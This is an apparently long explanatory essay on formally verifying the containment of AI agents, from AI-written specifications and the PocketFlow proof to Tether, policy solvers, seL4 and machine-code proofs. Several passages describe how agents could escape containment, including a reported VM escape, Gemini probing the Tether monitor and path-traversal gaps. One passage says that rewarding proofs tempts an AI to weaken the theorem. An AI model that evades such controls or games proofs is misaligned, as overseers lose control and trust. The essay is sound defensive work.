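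AI-written models often have this problem. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The model kept old votes from the servers, while the real code overwrites them. In the benchmark this example comes from, models written by frontier AI systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the actual code. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, recommend translating code into a model mechanically where possible. A check that takes less work is to run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results.

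A vacuous specification rules nothing out, often because its assumptions are impossible. If $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 9 \times 5 = 45$. Tolmach and Klaus cite an example from *FaithformBench* (Cornish and colleagues, 2026) in which an AI translator received the false claim that the answer is 51 and wrote a formal version in which $x$ is a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Cornish and colleagues require a faithful translation to keep false statements false. They found the same kind of silent correction in every specially trained translator they tested, and it was worst in those that were best at translating true statements.

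Swapping the order of "every" and "some" can have the same effect. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how this turns a substantial theorem about continuous functions into a trivial one that still passes Lean's type checks. For the bookkeeper, "there is a limit that every payment stays under" restricts the payments, but "for every payment there is a limit that it stays under" is always true, because each payment can have its own limit.

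Finally, a specification may just restate the code. Suppose a programmer mistypes the limit in the `pay` tool as 10,000 dollars. An AI system that derives the specification from the code will write "at most 10,000", and the proof will succeed.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often this happens. They gave three AI models 903 incorrect programs, with the requirements in plain language, and asked for specifications. A faithful specification should make verification fail, because the program is incorrect. Each model produced a faithful one for only about a quarter of the programs. In 185 cases, the incorrect program passed verification. According to the researchers' automatic classification, 111 of those specifications had adopted the program's error, and the other 74 were too weak to expose it.

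### Checking a specification

Mutation testing checks a specification by breaking the implementation on purpose and seeing whether the proof still succeeds. Amaral and Mendes (2025) built *MutDafny*, a tool that makes 40 kinds of change to programs in Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications alongside the code and a solver checks that the two match. They ran it on 794 real programs and found five weak specifications by examining some of the undetected changes.

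*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a stricter test. One of its programs computes how many rungs to add to a ladder, but the specification required only that the result not be negative. Silva and colleagues replaced the program with one that always returns 0, and it still passed verification. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the original returned 462. A change that passes verification might leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so they count it only if they find an input on which the results differ. They generate the inputs with the Hypothesis library. In one benchmark, 70.2% of the single-method specifications labelled strong were weak.

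"Weak" here means that the specification allows more than one output for some input. A safety bound is usually weak on purpose. The bookkeeper, for example, may pay 5 dollars or 500. The bound's designers therefore need mutations that do something forbidden. They could write one version of the tools that accepts an order for 1,001 dollars, another that follows a link out of the folder, and a third that doesn't count refused calls. The proof should fail for all three.

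One can detect impossible assumptions by having the verifier try to prove a contradiction from them. A proof shows that the specification is vacuous, but the assumptions may still be contradictory if the verifier finds none, because verifiers can't find every proof. Wang, Jiang and colleagues checked 7,081 AI-written specifications whose programs had passed verification, looking also for conditions that are always true. Outright vacuity was rare, with 104 cases. But only 42.3% of the specifications passed all three of the vacuity check, tests on concrete cases and a comparison with a reference specification. This probably overstates the problem, because a specification equivalent to its reference could fail the comparison if the verifier couldn't prove the equivalence. The references weren't always reliable either, and the researchers found likely defects in 36 of the 61 suspicious ones they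 reviewed.

Another check is to have two authors write the specification independently and compare the results. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had AI models formalise the numerical entry requirements of 96 clinical trials. In one role, a model wrote the conditions, and in the other, a model wrote a program that had to satisfy them. When the same small model filled both roles, the two versions agreed for only 59.3% of the documents that could be compared. Maji deliberately introduced some of the disagreement by asking for a literal reading in one role and an interpretation of the intent in the other.

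The two authors have to read the original text separately. When Maji gave both roles the same list of facts already extracted from the text, 50 of 52 programs passed on the first attempt and mutation testing found nothing wrong, but any error in the shared list would have gone unnoticed. Two copies of one model may also misread a text in the same way, so disagreement between them is more informative than agreement.

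### An empty field that passed every check

Moon and Varshney used several of these checks when AI models wrote the specification for their containment proof, and a vacuous condition still got through. To prevent the models from restating the code, they set up an "information barrier". The model that wrote the safety property saw the list of possible actions and a template, but not the implementation. They then applied three tests:

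- The specification has to be well-formed.
- Verification has to fail when someone strips the central part of the proof down to almost nothing.
- Verification has to fail when an AI model inserts a plausible error into the proof.

They tried this on two agents, with and without the barrier. One of the agents looked up documents before answering, and the template had no fields for some of what it did. Without the barrier, the AI model detected the mismatch and left the corresponding field empty. The safety condition applied to every item in that field, so with no items it was always true. The specification passed all three tests, and the verifier accepted the proof.

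The equivalent in the bookkeeping test would be a rule that every file in the list `files_read` is inside `/books`, in a model that never adds anything to the list. The agent could then read any file on the machine without breaking the rule. The tests missed the empty field because they altered only the central part of the proof, and the empty condition was in a conclusion drawn from it.

With the barrier in place, the AI model couldn't see the mismatch and used one of the template's fields as a stand-in, so the condition wasn't empty. Two agents and four runs are too few to show how common the problem is. Moon and Varshney propose also confirming that each safety condition's field can contain something during a run. A designer of the bookkeeping test would have to show at least one possible run in which `files_read` isn't empty.

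### When AI writes the specification

Tolmach and Klaus, like Kleppmann, see the specification as the new bottleneck, and they see the model as one too. They add that rewarding an AI agent for completing proofs gives it an incentive to weaken the theorem instead of finding the bug.

AI models can already write many specifications correctly. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to formalise 581 programming contest problems, and tested the results on inputs that included ones contestants had designed to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8%. Later models probably do better. But when an AI model judged the specifications instead, it missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught. Contest problems also come with a careful statement and many test cases, which a requirement like "don't let the bookkeeper do anything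 bad" lacks.

*Intent Formalization* (2026) calls validating specifications the central bottleneck, because only the user can say whether a specification is right. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise want people to keep control of this step, with AI helping to check that nothing is missing. This is practical only if people can understand the specification. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, sells a tool that works this way, described in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Customers write rules for an agent in plain English, and the software translates them into a formal language and checks every tool request against them. According to AWS, it also flags rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. AWS says the rules must be easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour for this approach to work at scale.

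The tool blocks any action that no rule allows. This makes omissions much less dangerous than in a system that allows everything by default, where a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed until an agent exploits it. If a permission is forgotten here, a legitimate action is blocked and somebody complains. A reviewer still has to look for permissions that are too broad. For the bookkeeper's four conditions, this could take an afternoon of concrete questions, such as whether the agent may pay the same invoice twice, which the policy above allows.

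## Proving that an agent's actions stay within the permitted set

The bookkeeper's four conditions restrict only the software that carries out the agent's requests, so a proof can cover that software without covering the AI system. Moon and Varshney call this software the containment layer. It receives a request from the language model, decides whether to carry it out, and returns the result. It is ordinary code that doesn't change when the model is retrained.

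### An AI system that may request anything

Moon and Varshney's proof represents the AI system as a procedure with a result type but no code, so Dafny's verifier must assume that the procedure may return any value of that type. The type, `Action`, lists the kinds of action and their arguments. For the bookkeeper, an `Action` would be `read_file` with any path, `run_python` with any program text, or `pay` with any amount and payee. The verifier has to show that the containment layer obeys the policy for every `Action`.

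The proof covers confused agents as well as hostile ones. It also covers an agent that plans its attack over hundreds of steps, because a plan can affect the containment layer only through a sequence of actions, and the proof holds for every sequence.

A real language model produces text, which a parser turns into an `Action`. If the parser misreads a request for $500 as one for $5,000, the policy still holds, because the containment layer treats the result like any other request. However, the parser must have no effects of its own. If it passed the text to Python's `eval` function, which runs text as code, the agent could act without requesting an action.

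### The theorem and its proof

The proof uses two descriptions of the containment layer. The abstract model is short enough for a reviewer to read, while the implementation describes the program in detail. For example, the bookkeeper's abstract model might count `steps` up from 0 and record payments in dollars, while the implementation counts `calls_left` down from 1,000 and records payments in cents.

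A refinement proof connects the two. It needs a rule for which states match, written $m \sim s$ for a model state $m$ and an implementation state $s$, and a similar rule for events. Here, states match when `steps` equals 1,000 minus `calls_left`, and payments match when the number of cents is 100 times the number of dollars. The implementation refines the model if three conditions hold:

- *Start:* The initial states match, so $m_0 \sim s_0$.
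- *Step:* Suppose $m \sim s$, and the implementation responds to action $a$ with event $e$ and new state $s'$. Then the model can respond to the same action with a matching event $d$ and a new state $m'$ such that $m' \sim s'$.
- *Policy:* If the model's step satisfies the model's policy $\Pi_M(m, a, d, m')$, the matching step of the implementation satisfies the implementation's policy $\Pi_I(s, a, e, s')$.

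Both descriptions must include some response to every action in every state, even if it's only a refusal. Under this condition, Moon and Varshney prove that if the abstract model satisfies $\Pi_M$ at every step for every sequence of actions, and the implementation refines the model, then the implementation satisfies $\Pi_I$ at every step, regardless of what chooses the actions.

To prove it, take any run of the implementation, with states $s_0, s_1, \dots$, actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$ and events $e_0, e_1, \dots$. The start condition gives $m_0 \sim s_0$. If $m_i \sim s_i$, the step condition gives a model step on the same action $a_i$, with an event $d_i$ that matches $e_i$ and a new state $m_{i+1} \sim s_{i+1}$. By induction, the model has a complete run with the same actions. The model satisfies its policy for every sequence of actions, so $\Pi_M(m_i, a_i, d_i, m_{i+1})$ holds for every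 $i$. The policy condition then gives $\Pi_I(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1})$ for every $i$.

The theorem is easy to prove. It is harder to show that a particular program meets the theorem's assumptions, which Dafny checks. Suppose a programmer forgets to test the counter, so the implementation can send a payment when `calls_left` is 0. In the matching model state, `steps` is 1,000 and the only possible event is "nothing". No model step matches the payment, so the step condition fails and Dafny rejects the proof.

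### A permitted request and a refused one

Suppose the bookkeeper has used 412 steps and requests a payment of $900 to a paper supplier. The containment layer confirms that the amount is positive and at most $1,000, and that `calls_left`, currently 588, is above 0. It sends an order for 90,000 cents to the simulated bank and reduces `calls_left` to 587. In the model, the event is a payment of $900, and `steps` goes from 412 to 413. The new states match, and the step satisfies all four conditions.

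The agent then requests $1,200. The containment layer sends no order, tells the agent it refused the request, and reduces `calls_left` to 586. In the model, the event is "nothing" and `steps` becomes 414. This step also satisfies the policy, because no order was sent.

The code has one branch for amounts that pass the check and another for all the rest. In the first branch, the amount is at most $1,000 because the program has just tested it. In the second, the program sends no order. The verifier can therefore cover every possible amount with two short arguments instead of checking each amount separately, which is why such proofs can take a computer only seconds.

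### What the PocketFlow proof covers

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a roughly 100-line framework for building agents. A developer describes an agent as a graph of tasks, and PocketFlow's central loop moves from one task to the next based on the action chosen. Their version has four types of action and enforces three limits. The agent may read only files under a given folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take at most a fixed number of steps.

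AI models did most of the work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs. When a proof failed, the AI model could edit only the file containing the proof, so it could not weaken the main theorem. The four runs described earlier covered a file-reading agent workflow and a document-lookup agent workflow, each with and without the information barrier. Dafny accepted every final proof, in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through a workflow. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (pieces of text that a language model reads or writes), and the runs without the barrier used 25–56% more than those with it.

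In one of the four runs, the limit on tools was the vacuous condition described earlier. The limit on files is also weak, because in the lemma that Moon and Varshney print, it only tests whether the path starts with the name of the permitted folder. The path `/books/../payroll`, which leads to `/payroll`, passes this test, and so does `/books_private/salaries` if the folder's name has no slash at the end. Unless other code resolves the path before the check, an agent could read forbidden files without violating the property that Dafny proved.

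Dafny can translate a verified program into Python. Moon and Varshney ran the translated version on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. The guarantee applies to this version, not to the original PocketFlow code, and it depends on Dafny's verifier, its translator and the policy itself being correct. The proof doesn't cover timing, programs running at the same time, the operating system or the hardware.

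### Effects outside the interface

The theorem is about events in the model. Moon and Varshney add a corollary about the real system: if every outside effect of the running system corresponds to an event in the model, then every outside effect satisfies the policy. The proof can't establish this condition, called effect exclusivity, because an effect missing from the model is also missing from the proof.

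It can be false in many ways. A tool's code might contact the internet directly, or a memory error in a tool might let the agent run its own instructions. Moon and Varshney give the example of Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let an ordinary program gain an administrator's powers. Researchers disclosed it in April 2026, after it had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade.

Designers can make the assumption more plausible by restricting access to credentials. *Proof of Execution* (2026) derives a similar assumption, that the record of an agent's actions is complete, from a rule that only the component carrying out actions has the credentials for them. For the bookkeeper, only the `pay` tool would have the key that the simulated bank requires. The bank would then ignore any messages from a Python program. This works only for effects that require a credential, so it wouldn't stop a program from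 filling up the disk.

The alternative is to enforce the policy at a lower level than tool calls. *ActPlane* (2026) does this in the operating system, because programs that an agent starts can bypass a check on tool calls. However, ActPlane lets agents write the policies, which would be a poor choice for an experiment meant to test whether the agent is trustworthy.

Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as AI systems grow more capable, because it depends only on facts about deterministic code. The theorem does hold even for a superhuman agent if there is no other route to the outside, but testers can never be certain of that. A stronger agent is more likely to find an undiscovered route, so the same proof justifies less confidence in the safety of an experiment on it. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, cites a Trail of Bits test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber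 escaped from a virtual machine, a simulated computer often used as a sandbox. It succeeded often enough to convince the tester that off-the-shelf virtual machines can't contain such agents.

### When one action is "run any command"

Suppose the developers add a tool called `run_command`, which passes any text to the computer's command line. The containment proof still succeeds if the model represents each use as the event "a command started". But the proof now mainly guarantees that the agent starts at most 1,000 commands, and a single command can delete every file in the folder. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a general-purpose action like this reduces the guarantee to whatever protection surrounds that action.

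The bookkeeper already has such an action in `run_python`. The proof that `read_file` stays inside `/books` is of little use by itself, because only the sandbox can stop a Python program from opening the payroll. Removing `run_python` would prevent the developers from testing how the agent uses it. Screening the program's text is unreliable, because what a program does can depend on files it reads while running.

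Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) built *Tether*, a monitor that checks the effects of commands against a policy. Tether runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, which keeps its changes separate from the real files. It records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, and holds back network traffic. It then uses these records to infer a list of abstract actions of 11 kinds, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. Tether applies the changes to the real files if the policy permits every action, and discards them otherwise.

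Tether also tracks where sensitive data has gone. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive file over it, and then uploads the report again with the same command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because copying the sensitive file over the report gave the report that file's label.

The policy and the rules for updating labels are in Lean, so Sistla and colleagues could prove facts about runs of any length. One of these is that secret data never enters the agent's context, meaning the text that the language model works from. In simplified form, files have one of four labels, Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret, and the agent has a label $T$ for the most sensitive thing it has seen. After the agent reads a file with label $\ell$, its new label is

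$$T' = \max(T, \ell).$$

The policy permits reading a file or receiving network data only if $\ell \le \text{Sensitive}$, and no other action changes $T$. So if $T \le \text{Sensitive}$ before an action, it remains so afterwards, and by induction $T$ never reaches Secret. Sistla and colleagues used an AI model to write proofs of seven such properties for their full 24-rule policy, and Lean checked the proofs.

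These proofs assume that Tether infers the right abstract actions, which has not been proven. If Tether overlooked a copy, a secret could keep the label Public. Sistla and colleagues tested the inference by generating chains of file operations and carrying out each operation by a randomly chosen method. They also had an AI agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash, try to get past the monitor. Its success rate was 40% against an early version and 0% two versions later. One of the gaps they fixed involved hard links, which give a single file two names. A stronger attacker might find gaps that Gemini 3.8 Flash missed, so growing AI capability threatens this guarantee more directly than one that rests on a narrow interface.

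On recorded runs from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 4.7% of harmless runs. Auto Mode, the AI-based monitor in Anthropic's coding agent, caught 91.6% of the same attacks with its default settings and wrongly blocked 9.7% of harmless runs. Tether's perfect score somewhat overstates its performance, because Sistla and colleagues had refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks and left out runs with effects that Tether can't yet trace, such as database queries. They also estimate that no formal monitor can judge 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other, because the judgment depends on the meaning of what the agent writes.

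When Tether can't determine what a program did with its data, it assumes that information passed from any file the program read to any file it later wrote. This prevents some leaks from going unnoticed, but it also causes false alarms. For example, an agent that searches a whole disk for a word can trigger one because it opens every secret file, even if it never uses their contents.

### Proofs about the policy

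Moon and Varshney prove that software enforces a given policy. But a long policy may itself permit something its author didn't intend, especially if people keep changing it while an agent works. A constraint solver can check for this.

Suppose the bookkeeper needs exchange rates, which are in a CSV file (a simple table) outside `/books`. An administrator changes the policy to allow reading any file that is inside `/books` or has a name ending in `.csv`. To find out whether the change permits too much, the administrator can write the new policy and the intended limits as formulas and ask whether there is a request $r$ such that

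$$\text{New}(r) \wedge \neg\,\text{Allowed}(r),$$

where $\text{New}(r)$ means that the new policy permits $r$, and $\text{Allowed}(r)$ means that $r$ reads either a file in `/books` or the exchange-rate file. The solver might return `/payroll/salaries.csv`. If it shows instead that no such $r$ exists, the new policy stays within the intended limits for every possible request. This is called a containment query.

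*What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) describes the use of such queries in OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for restricting agents. OpenShell translates its policies into formulas for Z3, a widely used SMT solver. Watson cites as a precedent AWS's proofs about its cloud access policies, which determine who may use a customer's servers and stored files. Agents pose a similar problem, except that their permissions may change during a single long task.

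Policy errors often come from rules that are harmless on their own. *Policy Prover*, a guide to a Z3-based checker for sandbox policies, gives the example of a read-only file system in which another setting makes one folder writable. Proof is also needed when an AI writes the policy. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) warns that an agent may fit a policy to the existing tests, so that the policy passes them all but fails on other inputs. Google's policy checker also uses Z3.

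A solver can be sure of reaching an answer only if the policy language is restricted enough. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives this as a reason NVIDIA adopted Cedar. Comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that a program can always settle the comparison in principle. AWS's AgentCore tool for writing agents' rules in plain English also uses Cedar as its formal language. Hadarean, in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, starts, like Moon and Varshney, from the premise that nobody can guarantee a language model's decisions in advance.

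Sistla and colleagues point out that the solvers in both OpenShell and Cedar check each action separately. Two payments of $600 for the same invoice are each within the bookkeeper's limit, so checking either one alone reveals no violation. AWS has released another tool, Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier tool calls. Such rules are meaningless without a trustworthy record of events (InfoQ, 2026). If one call to `run_python` sends 100 payments by another route, the record may contain only that call.

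A successful query establishes a fact about the policy that remains true however capable the agent becomes. The result depends on Z3 being correct, the formulas meaning the same as the policy the software enforces, and every request reaching the software. A containment proof can establish part of this by showing that the software enforces the policy on every request it receives. But the proof doesn't cover requests that never reach the software, so it too depends on effect exclusivity.

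### Skills that come with a proof

An agent may also acquire new abilities during an experiment by loading a skill, which is a folder of plain-language instructions, often with scripts, for a particular kind of task. For example, the bookkeeping agent might download a skill for matching invoices with orders. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, wants each skill to come with evidence that it uses only the capabilities it declares, such as reading files or accessing the network.

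Metere combines three checks. The first analyses a skill's scripts without running them and lists every kind of effect they could have, erring towards too many rather than too few. In the second, the software that handles tool requests accepts a request only if the skill has declared the capability it needs. The third searches for a sequence of requests that would change something without an approved entry in the log. The computer that loads the skill repeats all three checks, so using the skill doesn't require trusting its author.

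This resembles proof-carrying code, but the guarantee depends on the program that analyses the scripts as well as on a small proof checker. Metere's theorem assumes that this analysis is sound, but the released version scans the scripts for known patterns. A scanner that looks for the text `os.system`, for example, would miss a script that assembles the name from two pieces while running. Metere's scanner treats some ways of building code at run time as capable of any effect, but this doesn't prove that its list of patterns is complete.

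The released program also differs from the theory in how it searches. Metere expects the search to cover about 100 requests and suggests using an SMT solver. The program instead tries every sequence. With 10 declared capabilities, there are $11^8$, or about 214 million, sequences of eight requests, and $11^{100}$ sequences of 100 requests, which is far too many to try.

The definition of success is also stricter than what Metere proves. It requires every capability in the record to be one the skill declared, even for refused requests, but nothing stops a language model from requesting a forbidden action. The proof shows only that forbidden requests have no effect, which is the property that matters for safety. The definition is easy to fix by leaving out refused requests.

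Even a flawless version would guarantee less than the bookkeeper's policy requires. The theorem covers kinds of capability, so a skill that may order payments may order them for any amount unless something else limits them. Metere acknowledges that the theorem doesn't prevent the agent from revealing private information in an ordinary message to the user. It also doesn't help with `run_python`, because the agent writes those programs during the test and there is no script to analyse beforehand. Metere advises against seeking this certificate for skills that run arbitrary code.

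The tool-request check in Metere's design holds for any language model, however capable, as long as nothing bypasses it. The script check is more vulnerable to progress in AI, because an AI system that writes a malicious skill can read the scanner's published patterns and try to write code that matches none of them.

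## Proving the operating system, compiled code and hardware beneath the sandbox

In Moon and Varshney's proof, only the containment layer can change its own state. On a real machine, the bookkeeper's `calls_left` is a number at an address in memory, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, has to stop other programs from writing to that address. If a kernel flaw lets a program started by `run_python` write there, the agent can give itself a million more steps. The theorem is still true of the model, but it no longer applies to the running system, because another program can now change the containment layer's state.

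Every layer beneath the tools can fail in a similar way. When the agent calls `read_file`, a Python interpreter runs the tool's code, a C library turns the request into a system call, Linux finds the file, and the processor executes the instructions of all three. Linux alone has tens of millions of lines of code, and a Docker container shares the kernel of the machine it runs on.

Nobody has verified a whole kernel the size of Linux. Researchers have verified much smaller kernels, which can confine Linux and everything that runs on it. They have also verified programs that run on Linux, under assumptions about how Linux behaves.

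### From security property to machine code in seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, which means it does only the jobs that need full control of the processor, such as dividing up memory and passing messages. File systems and network drivers run on top of it as ordinary programs. A program can use a piece of memory or send a message to another program only if it holds a capability, a token that the kernel keeps and that programs can't forge. A designer could put the bookkeeper's Python programs, its tools and the network driver in separate components. The Python component would get a capability to send messages to the tools but none for the network driver.

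The seL4 project describes a chain of machine-checked proofs. Functional correctness means that the C code does only what the specification allows. Binary correctness means that the machine code does what the C code does. The security proofs show that the kernel specification stops a program from changing data without authorisation (integrity), interfering with other programs' access to resources (availability), or learning information without authorisation (confidentiality).

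For integrity, the links join up easily. Let $B(X)$ be the set of all runs that are possible according to a description $X$, and let $I$ be the set of runs in which no program makes an unauthorised change. Then the proofs give

$$B(\text{machine code}) \subseteq B(\text{C code}) \subseteq B(\text{specification}) \subseteq I.$$

So no run of the machine code contains an unauthorised change, and a reviewer can work from the specification without reading the C.

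Confidentiality is harder to prove, because a single run can't show whether information leaked. The proof has to show that an observer sees the same thing in any two runs that differ only in the secret. Suppose the specification says that newly allocated memory may contain anything. A kernel can satisfy this specification in every run and still give a program memory that contains payroll data, which the program can then read. To rule out such leaks, the specification must not leave the implementation this kind of choice.

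*seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announced that the verification company Proofcraft had proved confidentiality for the seL4 kernel on 64-bit Arm processors (AArch64), the last property remaining after functional correctness and integrity. The announcement concerns the kernel's implementation code. Proofs that the compiled binary is correct are available only for some configurations, so anyone relying on seL4 has to check which proofs exist for their own hardware.

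According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the original proof was finished in 2009.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

Over the same period, the seL4 developers did report defects in unverified code and assumptions. Even verified configurations had small defects in each category: the boot code, the hardware assumptions and the compiler assumptions. There were also defects in unverified configurations, including those for multiple processor cores and for Intel's virtualisation extensions.

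Test servers for AI experiments usually have dozens of cores, and a designer would probably run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4 because most of an agent's tools expect Linux. On an Intel server, a designer who wants to use multiple cores and run that virtual machine has to give up seL4's verified configurations.

The project's public list of assumptions, *What the Proofs Assume*, includes correct boot code, correct handling of the processor's caches, and hardware that works as the model describes. Memory chips can violate the last assumption. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of a chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which changes the data there even though the kernel never permitted a write.

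The confidentiality theorem also doesn't rule out leaks through timing, because its model doesn't include how long a memory read takes. Programs that share a cache can affect how long each other's reads take, so one program can learn about another by timing its own reads.

Network cards, disks and graphics processors can also undermine the proofs, because they can read and write memory directly, without the kernel approving each access. This is a large problem for machines with AI chips. The proofs apply only if these devices are trusted, or if separate hardware called an IOMMU limits which memory each device can reach.

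The security theorems also hold only if the system is set up correctly. Integrity requires that isolated components have no write access to each other. Confidentiality holds between domains, which are groups of programs that the kernel schedules separately, but not necessarily between programs in the same domain. Developers can describe the intended capabilities in a language called capDL, and in some configurations a verified program sets up the system to match that description at boot. This would prevent an error like the forgotten network setting in Docker, unless the description itself contains the mistake.

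### Isolation in a commercial cloud

Most testers rent virtual machines from a cloud provider. A hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer, isolates these machines from each other. In December 2025 AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small part of its hypervisor that separates virtual machines on servers with its Graviton5 processors. AWS uses formal verification to prove this separation, so an ordinary commercial service now uses a kind of proof previously found in specialised systems.

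For the bookkeeping test, such a proof covers the isolation between the tester's virtual machine and those of other customers. It doesn't rule out the bookkeeping agent sending the payroll over the virtual machine's own network connection, which is allowed because most customers want one. The tester still has to block that connection in the network settings. The proof also doesn't cover separation between the agent and the containment layer if both run in the same virtual machine. To get verified isolation between them, the tester has to run them in separate virtual machines.

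### When the compiler changes the program

A proof about source code may not hold for the machine instructions that a compiler produces from it. Suppose the `pay` tool checks that an amount is at most $1,000, but a faulty compiler treats the check as always true and removes it to make the program faster. The running program then accepts any amount, even though the check is still in the source code.

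An attacker can exploit such errors. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines this threat for systems that produce cryptographic evidence that a given program ran correctly. The researchers had AI agents turn known bugs in LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, into Rust programs that trigger them. They also had an agent search for malicious patches that leave the meaning of the source code unchanged but could lead to an exploit when a particular compiler bug miscompiles the code. This is a reason for caution when an AI system writes part of its own containment software, because a reviewer and a proof checker could both correctly approve the source code and the machine code could still be unsafe.

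A verified compiler removes this problem. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that the machine code preserves the meaning of the source. The seL4 project quotes independent researchers who tested compilers with randomly generated programs. By early 2011, CompCert was the only one in which they couldn't find a mistranslation, despite testing it for about six years of processor time.

In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents verify parts of a widely used decompression library over 1,595 sessions, while people kept control of the models and specifications. The proofs are about Clight, a simplified form of C that CompCert uses as a step in its translation. The results carry over to the machine code if someone compiles the library with CompCert, but an ordinary compiler would have to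 be trusted. The work also exposed an error in how the library handles an empty input. Its functional correctness proofs show only that a function gives the right result *if* it finishes.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports proofs for two libraries already in use. People wrote the statements to be proved, and an AI system wrote the proofs without changing the executable code. The proofs are about Rust source code, so whether they hold for the compiled code also depends on the compiler.

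The alternative is to prove the property of the machine code rather than the source code. The proof then relies on a mathematical model of the processor's instructions instead of on the compiler. It also has to cover any library code built into the program. For example, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a zlib error that would have blocked a memory-safety proof of the complete machine code until someone fixed the Lean runtime.

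### AI-written proofs about machine code

Machine code is tedious for people to reason about because it has lost the names, types and structure of the source. This is much less of an obstacle for AI systems. In October and November 2026, three groups published large proofs of this kind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes its work with the verification company Theorem. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes work by the security firm Zellic and its partner V12. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work.

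| | Anthropic and Theorem | Zellic and V12 | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 test entry points in 123 libraries | A complete program that uses glibc, the usual C library on Linux | A test program built on Signal's messaging library |
| Guarantee | No crash, memory error or failed assertion, for any input under 64 MB | Every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way | Secrecy and authentication properties of one-to-one messaging |
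| Processor model | RISC-V | 64-bit x86 | AArch64 |
| Outside the theorem | Other functions, threads, libraries loaded at run time, hardware faults | Threads, libraries loaded at run time, other processor models | The rest of the library |

As a small example of such a proof, suppose a program copies input bytes into a 64-byte buffer that starts at address $b$, and a register $i$ counts the bytes copied. On each pass, the machine code leaves the loop if $i = 64$ or the input has ended. Otherwise it stores the next byte at address $b+i$ and adds 1 to $i$. The prover shows that $0 \le i \le 64$ at the start of every pass. This holds on the first pass, when $i = 0$. If the program stores a byte, it has just checked that $i \ne 64$, so $i$ is at most 63 and the address is inside the buffer. Adding 1 then leaves $i$ at no more than 64. The argument covers inputs of every length. In a real program,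 the prover needs thousands of such facts, and each has to account for everything else the instructions might have changed.

### No crash on any input under 64 MB

Anthropic and Theorem started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, feeding programs huge numbers of random or mutated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzz test contains a rough specification, which is that the library function it calls should not crash. Anthropic and Theorem turned this specification into a theorem about the compiled program. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq checked them.

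The theorem covers vastly more cases than any fuzzer could. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

According to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs come to about 180 million lines, 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. A program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. The project took a few weeks.

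The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years makes the new work look somewhat better than it is, because "doesn't crash" is a much weaker property than "does exactly what the specification allows". A decompressor that returned an empty file for every input would meet the weaker standard, unless the fuzz test happened to check the output. Even so, the cost has fallen enormously. Few organisations would have paid for no-crash proofs of 123 libraries at close to the old price.

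Preventing memory errors is very important in a sandbox, because attackers often use them to take over a program. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Electronic invoices are often in XML. If the bookkeeper's `read_file` tool used a flawed library to read them, a supplier could attack the tool with a specially made invoice, even if the agent behaved well.

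The result would protect the tool only if the theorem covered how the tool calls the library. The proof is about the small program that runs the fuzz test, so it doesn't extend to functions that the test never calls. The proof also assumes a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and an idealised Linux. The last assumption fails if an agent can tamper with the real Linux.

Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. To check the description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. OpenNET reports that the two agreed 99.95% of the time and that known edge cases account for the rest.

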